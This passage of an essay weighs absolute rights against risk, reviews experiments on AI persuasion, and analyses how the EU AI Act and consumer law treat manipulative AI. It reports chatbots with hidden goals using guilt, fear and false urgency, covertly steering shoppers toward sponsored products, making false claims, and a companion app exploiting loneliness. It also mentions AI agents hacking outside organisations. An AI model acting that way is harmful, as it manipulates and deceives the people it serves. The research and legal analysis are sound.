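The remaining option is a risk threshold. Suppose the law forbids any act with more than a 5% chance of violating freedom of thought, whatever good it might do, and allows less risky acts if their benefits are large enough. A company sends one message to Anna and another to Ben. Each message has a 4% chance of violating its recipient's right and enough benefit to justify that risk, so the law allows each one. If the two risks are independent, the chance of at least one violation is 1 − 0.96 × 0.96, or 7.84%, which is over the threshold. The law therefore forbids sending both messages, even though it allows each one whether or not the company sends the other. Huemer thinks a sound moral theory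 should not produce this result.

An absolutist could apply the threshold to the total risk from everything the company does. But if each message carries an independent risk of only 0.1%, the company's total risk exceeds 5% at its 52nd message, so no service with thousands of users could operate. Huemer makes the same point about criminal courts. Every large justice system sometimes convicts innocent people, so a cap on the total risk would rule out criminal trials. It is also hard to say whose acts should count. Counting other companies' messages may leave a new firm with no allowance before it opens, while excluding them could let a large firm reset its total by dividing itself into subsidiaries.

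A more appealing answer sets the limit for each person separately. *Deontology, Individualism, and Uncertainty* (Aboodi, Borer and Enoch, 2008) defends such limits on the ground that absolutists have never favoured adding up claims across people. If Anna and Ben each face a 4% risk, the company may write to both, because nobody's risk exceeds 5%. The problem returns if both messages go to Anna, since her combined risk could exceed 5%. Huemer also shows that a limit per person can lead to perverse choices. A company with a million users could run a scheme certain to violate the rights of 40,000 of them, provided it picked them at random, because each user's risk would be only 4%. Yet it could not send a single message with a 5.1% chance of violating one person's rights.

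Absolutists sometimes try to avoid probabilities by forbidding only what a person intends, since people usually know their own intentions. This resembles the argument from attempts, on which the companion company commits a wrong as soon as it tries to bypass a user's reasoning. Huemer objects with the case of a pilot who bombs a city to frighten the enemy into surrender. The pilot says he did not intend to kill innocent people, because his plan would have worked just as well if everyone in the city had been a soldier. The companion company can similarly say that it wanted renewals and would have been equally happy if users had renewed after careful thought. Most people would reject both excuses and say that having good reason to expect the wrong is enough. But then somebody has to set another threshold, for how good the reason must be.

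Huemer recommends giving violations very large weight, but not absolute weight. A 4% chance of a violation should then count 4% as much as a violation that is sure to happen, and sufficiently great benefits can outweigh it. That would make freedom of thought a strong qualified right. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, is less willing to give up absolutism. Barrington argues that the four leading absolutist theories of risk each fail at least one of five reasonable tests, and proposes another, which first rules out acts that do too badly by a measure of duty and then compares the consequences of the rest.

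Judges have applied absolute prohibitions to uncertain harms without resolving Huemer's objection. The European Court of Human Rights does not allow a state to deport someone who faces a "real risk" of torture abroad. In *Saadi v. Italy* (2008), Italy wanted to deport a man it suspected of terrorism to Tunisia, and the British government intervened to argue that the danger he posed should be weighed against the risk of torture. The court refused, holding that the prohibition is absolute once there is a real risk. Deportation may still go ahead when the risk is below that threshold, so a country that deports thousands of people at slightly lower risk will almost certainly send some of them to be tortured. The rule is open to Huemer's objection for this reason, but most human rights lawyers would still defend it as the best available.

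A ban on AI techniques could work similarly. Parliament would prohibit methods that carry a real risk of interfering with thought, however profitable they are, and leave less risky methods to ordinary law. It would not have to measure the effect of each message or wait until someone had suffered. But a court that assesses the risk of torture has reports on the prisons in the country concerned. Parliament would also need at least some evidence of what influence techniques do to people to decide which ones pose a real risk.

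## What experiments show about personalized AI persuasion

When Alegre argued in 2017 that states need not wait for proof that microtargeting works, there was little good evidence either way. Researchers have since tested AI persuasion on more than 100,000 people, mostly in 2025 and 2026. Their experiments leave little doubt that a chatbot can change people's opinions within minutes. It is much less clear whether having data about a person makes a chatbot more persuasive, or whether manipulating people works better than giving them facts.

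It is easy to confuse a personalized chatbot's total effect with the effect of the personalization. Suppose a chatbot that has a voter's profile moves her 9 points towards a policy on a 100-point scale. If the same chatbot would have moved her 8.5 points without the profile, the profile added half a point. A ban on profiling would prevent that half point and leave the other 8.5.

### The older evidence

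*Psychological Targeting as an Effective Approach to Digital Mass Persuasion* (2017) dates from before the chatbot era and is now mainly of historical interest. Sandra Matz and colleagues used Facebook likes to guess who was extraverted or open to new experiences, then ran advertisements written to suit each group, reaching about 3.7 million people. Matching advertisements drew up to 40% more clicks and up to 50% more purchases than mismatched or untailored ones. Critics replied that Facebook's delivery software, not chance, chose which users saw each advertisement, so the groups might have differed from the start. The increases were also small in absolute terms, because hardly anyone who saw an advertisement bought the product.

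Robert Epstein and Ronald Robertson's *The Search Engine Manipulation Effect* (2015) asked undecided voters to research candidates on a mock search engine. When the engine put pages favouring one candidate at the top, support for that candidate rose by 20% or more, and many participants didn't notice the bias. That figure is relative, so a candidate who went from 50 supporters to 60 gained 20%. In four of the five experiments, Americans were choosing between the leaders in an Australian election, about whom they presumably knew little. People with firmer opinions and other sources of news might have been swayed less.

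### What a few minutes of conversation does

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiments on persuasion by chatbots. Nearly 77,000 British adults rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, talked for an average of nine minutes with one of 19 language models instructed to persuade them, and then rated the statement again. Compared with a control group that had no persuasive conversation, people moved 9.4 points in the average condition. A 200-word message written by GPT-4o moved readers 6.1 points, and a conversation with the same model moved people about 3 points more.

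More recent models are more persuasive than skilled humans. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the topics, spent about eight paid hours preparing, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved people 8.3 points compared with a chat about a non-political subject, and the AI models moved people 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Professional canvassers from a fundraising company moved people 6.9 points, also less than the AI.

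The same team tested whether this advantage extends to behaviour. After a conversation with either Claude Opus 4.6 or a canvasser, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, the AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence and the canvassers by about 7 pence.

*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared chatbots with campaign videos. In the first experiment, nearly 13,000 Americans gave their views on one of two policies. After a chatbot argued that immigrants without legal status should pay the lower college fees charged to state residents, the share who agreed was 20.3 percentage points higher than in a placebo group. A campaign video lasting up to a minute raised it by 13.5 points. People spent several minutes with the chatbot, so the comparison doesn't show that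 it was more persuasive per minute.

Opinions about candidates in a real election move less. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments in the United States, Canada and Poland. According to Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, more than 2,300 Americans talked to a chatbot for about six minutes before the 2024 presidential election. When the chatbot argued for the candidate they opposed, voters moved almost 4 points towards one candidate and about 2.3 points towards the other. Nature Asia (2025) noted that the participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, so the effect in a real campaign is uncertain.

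### What personal data adds

A correction to a well-known experiment on personalization weakens its main lesson. *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 900 people debated topics such as school uniforms for about ten minutes, against either another person or GPT-4. Some opponents received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. When GPT-4 had this information, the odds that a participant would come to agree more with their opponent were 81% higher than with a human opponent who lacked it.

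That comparison combines the effect of an AI opponent with the effect of giving it personal data. Comparing GPT-4 with and without the data isolates the second effect. The original article reported that this difference was statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would rarely produce one so large. In September 2026, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues withdrew that claim in *Author Correction* because of a calculation error. The data raised the odds by an estimated 49%, but the plausible range ran from a 3% fall to a 128% rise. The experiment was too small to tell whether personalization helped.

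Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues tested several ways of personalizing AI conversations, in experiments large enough to measure a small effect. In the simplest, the model received the participant's starting opinion and their written reasons for it. More elaborate versions used nine further facts about each person, such as age and party, to train the system. They report that personalization added 0.43 points to an effect of 8.5 points, or about 5%, and that no method added more than one point.

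Smaller studies have had mixed results. In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, Matz and colleagues (2024) found that people rated AI-written messages as more persuasive when the messages matched their personality or politics. These ratings don't show that people changed their minds, although some participants also said they would donate more. In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) found that tailored messages were not clearly better than a generic one. In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, Kobi Hackenburg and Helen Margetts found no advantage for tailored messages either. But in *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024), they stressed that they had tested one model with one method and expected later experiments to find some advantage.

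Most of these studies personalized messages using a few demographic facts, a personality score or a stated opinion. That is a fair test of an ordinary political campaign, which often knows little else about a voter. The companion app in the earlier example can draw on eight months of private conversations, an inferred fear of rejection and a good estimate of when its user feels lonely. Knowing a user's age and party is almost no help in working out how to make him feel guilty, or when. The small effect of demographic tailoring is therefore weak evidence about the techniques that a narrow ban would cover.

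### The Reddit experiment

Researchers at the University of Zurich tested AI persuasion on people who did not know they were in an experiment, to avoid the artificial setting of paid surveys. They used r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where members post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. A member who finds a reply convincing awards it a "delta". From November 2024 to March 2025, the researchers posted AI-written replies through accounts that appeared to belong to ordinary users.

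*Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), the team's summary, describes three kinds of AI reply. Generic replies used only the member's post. Personalized replies also used the member's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, as guessed by a model from up to 100 of their earlier posts and comments. The third kind imitated the style of replies that had won deltas. Personalized replies won deltas 18.0% of the time, generic replies 16.8%, imitations 9.0% and human replies 2.7%.

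The human figure is a poor comparison because the researchers assigned only the AI versions to posts at random. The human average also includes every hasty comment on the forum, whereas software chose each AI reply from 16 drafts. The team dropped more than half of the 1,061 posts it had replied to because they were later deleted. This would distort the result if members who changed their minds were more or less likely to delete their posts. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* counts 137 deltas for 1,783 comments, or just under 8%. That is less than half the rate for generic replies, presumably because it includes follow-up comments and deleted posts.

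Comparing personalized with generic replies is fairer because they were assigned at random. But if the groups were about equal in size, the 1.2-point difference is about two deltas. Pursuit's *We can't tell if we're being persuaded by a person* adds that the researchers did not control for bots and trolls, so some of the members the AI persuaded may also have been AI.

The researchers dropped the study after the forum's members protested. According to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), the university stood by its approval of the research but gave the lead researcher a warning. Pursuit reports that the team had never sought approval for the change to personalized replies. Alegre's objection to Facebook's experiment on its users' moods applies to this one too.

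### Manipulative and factual methods

Experiments suggest that, at least in politics, AI persuades more by supplying information than by manipulation, so a ban on manipulative techniques might not remove most of the danger. Hackenburg and Tappin's team randomly assigned the models one of eight instructions. Models told to focus on facts and evidence moved people 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 points for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Models told to appeal to the listener's moral values did worse than those given the basic instruction. Across the eight instructions, the models were more persuasive when they made more factual claims.

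The 2026 experiments with debaters support this explanation. The AI wrote about 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and its advantage over the best group of debaters disappeared. But Chen and colleagues found that the same instruction to use information made GPT-4.1 less persuasive.

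The claims do not have to be true to persuade people. Hackenburg and colleagues found that GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 78% to 62% when they told it to focus on information. False claims do not seem to be especially persuasive, since a model told to make things up was no more persuasive than one told to use facts. But in Hackenburg and colleagues' 2026 experiments, people who heard more false claims were hardly any more likely to think that their partner had lied.

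It is therefore doubtful that this is an appeal to reason. A chatbot that makes 37 claims in a quarter of an hour, some of them false, gives its listener little chance to check them. Renzo judges an influence by whether it makes people respond worse to the reasons they have. By that test, making many inaccurate claims could be manipulation, while making many accurate ones would probably be persuasion. The experiments show that claims change opinions, but not whether people think about the claims or are just impressed by how many there are.

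Google DeepMind tested manipulation more directly in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a study of 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. The participants considered a public policy, an imaginary investment or an imaginary food supplement. One group read cards that argued for one side. The others talked to the model Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal. It had instructions to use manipulative methods such as guilt, fear and false urgency on some of them, and not to deceive the rest.

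In the policy conversations, instructing the model to manipulate people raised the share of replies containing a manipulative method from 8.8% to 30.3%. On most measures, the instruction did not change what people believed or did, though the manipulative version did better on one measure of belief about investments and one about supplements. In the policy conversations, people were less persuaded when the model appealed to their guilt or fear, and more persuaded when it made them doubt their surroundings or disparaged other groups. These are correlations, and the model may have appealed to guilt mainly when people were already resisting.

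The DeepMind results weaken the assumption that manipulative methods work better, but they don't show that hidden influence is weak. Both versions of the model concealed their goal, so both were manipulative by Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum's definition. Comparing them measures how much guilt and fear add to influence that is already hidden.

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) measured hidden steering in a shopping experiment where 2,012 people chose an e-book to keep. The researchers had secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored. When a chatbot listed the sponsored books first but described them neutrally, 26.8% of people picked one. When the chatbot was told to persuade people to choose sponsored books, 61.2% did. Fewer than a quarter of that group reported noticing any bias.

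Warning shoppers in advance and labelling the sponsored books reduced the share only to 55.5%, a difference that could be due to chance. If a rule banned only secret influence, a company could therefore comply by adding a label and lose few sales. But warnings may work better in other settings. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports that a short warning beforehand helped people resist a chatbot's political arguments.

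In the book experiment, the chatbot's persuasion changed the choices of about a third of shoppers, compared with neutral descriptions. Shoppers could swap their book for a dollar, and those the chatbot had steered kept theirs about as often as the others. When they learned what the chatbot had been doing, the share who kept their book fell by about 5 points. The persuasion did not leave shoppers with books they valued less, so a regulator who had to prove harm would probably find none.

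### How long the effect lasts and how many people it reaches

Most of the effect wears off. About a third of the effect on American voters remained after a month, according to *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary by Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai. In the 2025 British experiments, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. In the longest follow-up, participants in the debater experiments rated the issues again five to ten months later. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. About four and a half months after the fundraising conversations, participants got another chance to donate, and neither the AI nor the canvassers showed any remaining effect.

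Small effects can still involve many people. A shift of 2 points on a 100-point scale does not mean that 2% of people changed sides, so a calculation has to start from a yes-or-no question. In Chen and colleagues' first experiment, a chatbot that argued against raising the American minimum wage increased the share of people opposed by 13.6 percentage points. Suppose that a country has 40 million voters and that 5% of them, or 2 million people, have such a conversation:

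- Straight afterwards, 2,000,000 × 0.136 = 272,000 more people oppose the increase than would have done otherwise.
- If about a seventh of the effect remains after some months, as in the British follow-up, that leaves about 39,000 people.
- If personalization makes the conversations 5% more effective, it adds about 14,000 people at first and about 2,000 later.

The calculation uses figures from different countries and issues, so it is only a rough estimate. It also assumes that ordinary voters would pay as much attention as paid volunteers and that nobody would argue the other side. Even so, 39,000 votes could decide a close election, while the 2,000 due to personalization would matter only in an extremely close one.

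Reach may matter more than persuasiveness. Chen and colleagues estimated that a campaign video raised opposition to the same policy by 5.9 points. If 5 million people watched the video, it would persuade 295,000 of them, more than the chatbot did. Most people are more willing to watch a short video than to discuss the minimum wage with a chatbot.

### What laboratories cannot show about months of use

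Almost all the experiments described so far involved a single conversation with an unfamiliar chatbot. Users of companion apps return night after night without having to be persuaded, and what they say gives the software more information to use. Nobody knows how the effects of repeated conversations add up. If each weekly conversation left behind a shift of 1.9 points and the shifts accumulated, a person would move almost 99 points on a 100-point scale in a year. If later conversations only renewed the effect of the first, the total would stay near 1.9 points. The true figure is presumably somewhere in between, but single-session experiments cannot determine it.

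Some researchers have begun to follow people for longer. *Talk2AI* (2026) describes a dataset of 770 Italian adults who each discussed one topic, such as climate change, with the same AI model in four weekly conversations. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) reports a study closer to companionship, in which participants talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days, some about personal matters and some about other subjects. Talking to the AI changed whom people preferred to turn to with personal problems, even when they had not chosen that kind of support. A question about the minimum wage would not detect this kind of change in someone's habits and relationships.

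Four weeks is short compared with eight months, and ChatGPT was not being used to sell renewals. De Freitas's work on goodbyes remains the closest evidence about apps designed to keep their users. *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025) recruited people who already had AI companions and studied how they responded to a plain chatbot over four weeks. But researchers cannot randomly assign existing attachments, so they cannot easily tell whether an app made its users dependent or whether people inclined to depend on it were the ones who stayed.

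Ethics committees also limit what researchers can learn. DeepMind's team used imaginary investments and supplements because causing real losses would have been wrong, and its paper leaves companionship, romance and highly personalized methods aimed at vulnerable people to future work. No responsible university would let researchers exploit lonely people's fear of rejection for a year. Laboratory experiments will therefore probably never provide direct proof that the worst techniques cause serious harm. That evidence would have to come from companies' records or from studies of people already hurt.

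### What the results mean for a ban

Companies can no longer defend AI persuasion in general by saying that nobody has shown it to work. At least for chatbots instructed to change people's minds, the experiments also meet the scientific plausibility requirement in UNESCO's definition of precaution, which Alegre adopts. A legislature acting on the risk would have better evidence than Vicary's discredited popcorn figures.

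The results give less support to a ban on the particular practices Alegre named. Microtargeting and personality profiling are forms of personalization, which has added little persuasive effect in the best experiments. A ban on using personal data to persuade voters would have left about 95% of the effect in the British experiments intact. A campaign could comply by giving every voter the same chatbot, which could be well-informed and tireless without being very accurate.

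Defenders of a ban who think the attempt itself is wrong can reply that they never claimed profiling was the most effective method. Other defenders can reply that researchers have tested tailoring by age and party but have barely tested tailoring based on what people confide in private. This second reply is reasonable, but it depends on evidence that does not exist yet, so it is a stronger argument for a provisional ban or a duty to test than for a permanent ban.

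Critics of a ban can defend open debate by arguing that the strongest known method of political persuasion is to give people a great deal of information, which no free society would want to prohibit, and that the same method helps chatbots talk people out of conspiracy theories. This argument does not defend a shopping assistant that secretly works for a sponsor, and the measured effect of such assistants is far larger than any in the political experiments.

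## Laws and company rules that wait for evidence

The shopping assistant that secretly steered people towards sponsored books would probably be legal under the European Union's ban on manipulative AI. Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act prohibits manipulation only if it causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to, and the shoppers valued their books about as much as anyone else did. EU consumer law might well forbid the same assistant, because a practice need only be likely to distort a purchase. Some AI companies have their own rules, which apply once a model becomes dangerously good at manipulating people. Applying any of these rules requires some evidence of what a technique does, or could do, to people.

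### How the EU's ban changed

The European Commission's first draft of the ban, from 2021, covered only subliminal techniques intended to distort a person's behaviour, and only where physical or psychological harm was at least likely. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* describes how the ban expanded after the European Parliament proposed amendments. The final version also covers manipulative and deceptive techniques, harm to groups, financial harm, and techniques that distort behaviour without anyone intending them to. The companion app's renewal message is visible and costs its user money, so the first draft would hardly have applied to it.

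In the final text, legislators covered many more techniques but demanded more proof of what each one does. The harm now has to be "significant", and the technique must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision and lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made.

The prohibition has applied since 2 February 2025, and authorities have been able to enforce it since 2 August 2026. Offenders risk a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The European Commission's guidelines on the prohibited practices give the size of these fines as one reason to interpret the bans narrowly. The Commission's *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025) explains that the guidelines are not binding and that the Court of Justice of the European Union has final authority over what the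 Act means.

### Testing the companion app against Article 5(1)(a)

Under the guidelines, a case must meet four conditions. Someone must sell, supply or use an AI system; the system must use a covered technique; the technique must aim at or result in a material distortion of behaviour; and the distorted behaviour must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. The guidelines also require a plausible causal link between the technique, the behaviour and the harm, which the Future of Privacy Forum counts as a fifth condition. The companion company supplies an AI system, so a case against its renewal message would depend on the other conditions.

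The Act does not define manipulative techniques. The European Commission describes them as methods designed or objectively aimed to influence people in ways that undermine their autonomy, typically by exploiting biases, psychological weaknesses or circumstances. Its examples include a system that uses someone's personal data to tailor highly persuasive messages to them. The company's own records should be enough to show that its renewal message fits this description.

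Two likely defences would also be weak. The company might say that nobody there decided to exploit loneliness and that the software learned to use guilt by trial and error. But the guidelines cover systems that learn to manipulate people without anyone intending it, unless the behaviour is incidental and the provider has taken suitable precautions. The company might instead disclose the profiling and send the same message. That would get around a ban limited to hidden influence, but the AI Act can apply even when a person knows about the technique, if they cannot control or resist its effect.

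Article 5(1)(b), on exploiting vulnerabilities, would not help the user. Under the guidelines, it does not cover loneliness, since anyone may be lonely, but Article 5(1)(a) may cover exploiting a person's loneliness.

A technique qualifies if it has either the objective or the effect of materially distorting behaviour. The guidelines always require a plausible link between the technique and an effect on behaviour, even though the word "objective" seems to cover failed attempts, as Alegre would want. The effect need not have happened yet, but an authority needs enough indication, from scientific knowledge or from information about the system in use, that the effect is likely or that the system can produce it.

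A company that words its appeals according to star signs would therefore escape, even if it sincerely hoped to control its customers. The companion company is in a weaker position, because De Freitas's research on goodbyes gives some reason to think that guilt keeps users from leaving. But the guidelines also exclude minor influences. An authority would normally ask whether the technique is likely to impair the decision-making of an average member of the targeted group. That may be hard to argue if guilt raises renewals only from 50 to 52 in every 100 users. For highly personalized manipulation, the guidelines let the authority consider specific individuals instead.

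Read literally, Article 5(1)(a) requires a decision that the person would not otherwise have made. The companion app's user might have renewed anyway, and if he lay awake feeling guilty but then did what he had always intended, the article would not cover his case. The guidelines make this requirement easier to meet by basing the test on how the system is capable of affecting people's decisions. An authority would not have to establish what this user would have done without the message, but it would still need grounds to think that such messages change some people's decisions.

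The case would almost certainly fail to show significant harm, because the user can afford the fee and can cancel next year. To decide whether harm is significant, the guidelines consider its severity, context and cumulative effects, scale and intensity, duration and reversibility, and the vulnerability of the people affected.

Adding up the losses of many users would not help the authority much. If the subscription costs €60 a year and an extra 20,000 people renew because of the message, the company gains €1.2 million, while each person loses at most €60. Under the guidelines, the number of people affected is relevant, but the effects on individuals must always be material and significant.

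An authority might have a better case against the rest of the app. The guidelines describe a companion app that uses emotional cues to make people dependent on it, potentially leading to suicidal behaviour, and treat this as the kind of harm the Act addresses. Another app in the guidelines has a human-like design that makes users more engaged but is not likely to cause unhealthy attachment or other serious harm, and it falls outside the ban. The guidelines also accept that psychological harm may build up slowly and is hard to measure. So the eight months of conversation might be illegal if they were likely to make the user seriously dependent, while the renewal message, taken alone, would remain legal. By contrast, a ban on the technique of exploiting inferred weaknesses would prohibit the message but not necessarily the conversations.

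An authority has to link the technique to the distorted behaviour, and the behaviour to the harm. Under the guidelines, it matters whether the company could reasonably have foreseen the harm and what it did to prevent it. The guidelines excuse a provider when a user becomes depressed because of events in his private life that the provider did not know about. This excuse is harder to use the more a company knows about the user. The companion company could not easily use it, because its user has told the app about eating alone and about the friend who stopped answering.

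The harm condition permits uses of AI that Alegre would reject. In one of the guidelines' examples, a therapeutic chatbot uses subliminal techniques to steer people towards healthier habits, such as giving up smoking. The chatbot falls outside the ban because the discomfort of quitting is temporary and the health benefits outweigh it. The example does not depend on whether the smokers agreed to subliminal treatment. If the right to freedom of thought is absolute, their improved health could not justify influencing them subliminally without their consent.

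Defenders of the harm condition can point out that it allows practices that a broad ban on techniques might forbid but hardly anyone would want to abolish. For example, the guidelines allow a music service to secretly infer its listeners' moods and pick songs to suit them, and they allow security training that deceives employees with fake phishing emails. For children and other vulnerable groups, the guidelines recommend a precautionary approach when the evidence is uncertain and the potential harm is significant.

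The Act lets developers gather evidence before a product goes on sale. According to Inside Privacy, a blog by the law firm Covington, the Act does not apply to testing before release, so developers may experiment with techniques that might count as manipulative in a consumer product. The companion company could therefore have run a laboratory test comparing its guilt-inducing message with a plain notice, but Article 5 did not require it to.

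### The consumer-law test

The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, the EU's main law against dishonest selling since 2005, requires much less. A practice can be unfair if it is likely to lead the average consumer to make a decision about a purchase that they would not otherwise have made. The Court of Justice has held that the authorities need not prove that anyone's behaviour changed. The directive also sets no threshold of significant harm, so a company that tricks people out of €5 each can break the law.

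The directive's average consumer is reasonably well informed, observant and careful. No fixed percentage of people has to fall for a practice before it breaches the directive. An authority may rely on its own judgment of how the average consumer would typically react, and behavioural research can inform that judgment. The directive therefore requires some view of whether the practice works, but not an experiment.

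Renewing a subscription is a decision about a purchase, so consumer law gives regulators a better way to act against the companion company than the AI Act does. A regulator could argue that a message from a worried companion is likely to stop people cancelling. The company could reply that the average consumer knows a program writes the companion's lines. That reply is hard for the regulator to answer, because the company wrote the message specifically for someone who fears rejection and sent different messages to other people. The directive has a separate test for people who are vulnerable because of infirmity, age or credulity, but a lonely adult may not fit any of these categories. It also prohibits aggressive selling, one sign of which is that a trader knowingly exploits a misfortune serious enough to impair someone's judgment. Severe loneliness might qualify.

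Consumer law also covers only commerce, so it doesn't apply to a campaign that plays on a voter's fear of crime. The AI Act protects people in any setting, but only from significant harm. Neither law therefore fully reflects Alegre's principle that people have the same right as voters, shoppers, patients and suspects.

### The first review of the prohibitions

The European Commission must consider every year whether the AI Act's list of prohibited practices needs changing. It published its first conclusions in May 2026, in the *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689*. The report describes the prohibited practices as violating fundamental rights by their nature. If manipulation is one of them, defenders of a technique-based ban can fairly ask why it should be illegal only when it also causes significant harm.

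The Commission nevertheless set strict conditions for new prohibitions. It required "substantial evidence" that the current list fails to deal with a practice that undermines EU values or fundamental rights and is especially harmful and abusive. It also required a gap in other EU laws. It would be hard to show that a practice met this standard if it intruded on people's minds but had not visibly hurt anyone.

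Most of the member states at the May 2025 meeting saw no need to amend the list, and nine sent written statements saying the same. They reasoned that the prohibitions had applied for only a few months, that nobody could enforce them yet, and that there was little concrete data to justify a revision. These are sensible reasons to wait before judging whether the ban works, but they have no bearing on whether manipulative AI is safe.

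In the summer of 2025, the Commission also consulted companies, associations, researchers and members of the public, and received 547 responses. Just over 10% proposed further prohibitions. The Commission counted everyone who skipped the question as satisfied with the list, so the figures probably overstate support for it.

Several respondents asked about AI that enables addictive design or "dark patterns", meaning interfaces that trick or pressure people into choices. The Commission replied that the existing bans cover the most harmful cases and that consumer and platform law may cover others, and it promised to keep monitoring the issue. It also concluded that AI personas used for political messaging did not meet the threshold for prohibition, at least at the current stage of development.

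AI companions and mental-support chatbots came up repeatedly, and one member state asked whether self-help chatbots should count as high-risk systems, which have to meet safety requirements before they go on sale. The Commission answered that such products might fall under the existing bans if they harmfully manipulated people or exploited their vulnerabilities, and that rules on transparency, platforms and data protection might also apply. It wanted to monitor companions closely "in the coming years" and collect more evidence before deciding whether the law was adequate, which leaves users of companion apps with no new protection in the meantime.

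To look for evidence of actual harm, the Commission examined 3,791 incidents recorded between January 2024 and May 2025 by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. It excluded purely hypothetical risks. About 30% of the incidents deserved a closer look, and about two thirds of those, roughly 750, were in some way relevant to the prohibited practices. The Commission acknowledged that the database was incomplete and unverified and drew mostly on media reports.

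This method is reasonable for deepfakes and scams, where the victims usually learn what happened to them. It is badly suited to hidden influence. People who never notice they were influenced can't report it, so the database may be almost empty even when manipulation is widespread.

The report found one potential gap in the existing bans, involving AI that generates sexual images of children or of people who have not consented. The bans do not cover such systems because the systems harm the people in the images without manipulating them into doing anything. The Commission said a fuller assessment of the bans would have to wait until they had applied for at least a year and problems had begun to emerge.

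Legislators closed the gap without waiting for that assessment. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 added a ban on "nudification" apps and AI-generated child sexual abuse material. The ban began to apply on 2 December, as the European Commission announced in *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). The EU can therefore extend its list quickly, and its legislature can act without the practical experience the Commission prefers to have first. But this ban addressed harms with identifiable victims and a long record of incidents. Most victims of emotional targeting don't know they are victims, so the speed of this change gives little reason to expect a similar ban on that practice.

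The AI Act's first major enforcement test concerns hacking by AI agents, not manipulation. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic because their AI agents had hacked outside organisations. Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) reports that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers such incidents. No authority appears to have penalised anyone under Article 5(1)(a) so far, so we don't yet know how much proof of distortion and harm a regulator will need in practice.

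### What the Digital Fairness Act would add

On 11 November 2026 the Commission proposed the Digital Fairness Act, which would replace the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive with a regulation that applies directly throughout the EU. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) explains that the change would let the Commission itself pursue some widespread infringements and impose fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover. The European Parliament and the member states' governments have yet to take positions on the proposal, and the rules would start to apply 12 months after entering into force.

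The proposal combines three approaches to proof. Article 10(1) would ban online interfaces that are "likely to deceive or manipulate consumers" or otherwise likely to materially distort their economic behaviour. The ban would cover every trader with an online interface, while a similar rule in the Digital Services Act covers only online platforms. The ban would not require significant harm. Courts would have to decide whether an interface can be likely to manipulate people without being likely to change what they buy.

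Article 10(2) would go further and create a blacklist of deceptive designs that are unfair in all circumstances. An authority would only have to show that a trader used one of them. Euronews' *EU to blacklist ten online design 'traps', leaked draft shows* (2026) reported two days before the proposal came out that a leaked draft listed ten. The Commission could also add to the blacklist without passing a new law, which it cannot do with the AI Act's prohibitions. Ordinary consumer law would then ban a list of techniques without needing a theory of the inner forum to support the bans.

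Article 13 of the proposal, on personalized prices, again depends on harm. It would forbid a trader to set prices by profiling only if this were reasonably likely to cause harm and the trader knew with reasonable certainty that the customer was a minor or vulnerable. If the companion company charged lonely users more, it could argue that it was not certain they were vulnerable. Under Alegre's third protection, the higher price would penalise people for what the company had inferred about their minds, whether or not they suffered any further harm.

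The preferred option in the Commission's impact assessment included a general ban on personalized advertising that exploits consumers' vulnerabilities, which would have suited the case of the companion app's user. The proposal leaves out this ban. Article 12 would prohibit advertising based on profiling only if the trader knows with reasonable certainty that the consumer is a minor, or if the advertising uses especially sensitive categories of data, such as health or political opinions. However, the proposal would widen the test for vulnerable consumers to include a misfortune or circumstance grave enough to impair their judgment. A regulator could try to argue that severe loneliness qualifies.

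Writing for European Digital Rights, a network of civil liberties groups, Domínguez de Olazábal (2026) welcomes the proposal's new prohibitions in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* but argues that too much responsibility still falls on individuals. One example may be the off switch for addictive features that Stanciuc (2026) describes in *Digital Fairness Act*. A user who feels he needs his companion is perhaps the least likely to use it. The Commission estimates that its measures would prevent €13.7 billion a year in losses to consumers, including the value of their time. A rule that needs no proof of harm in each case may therefore still rest on evidence of harm overall.

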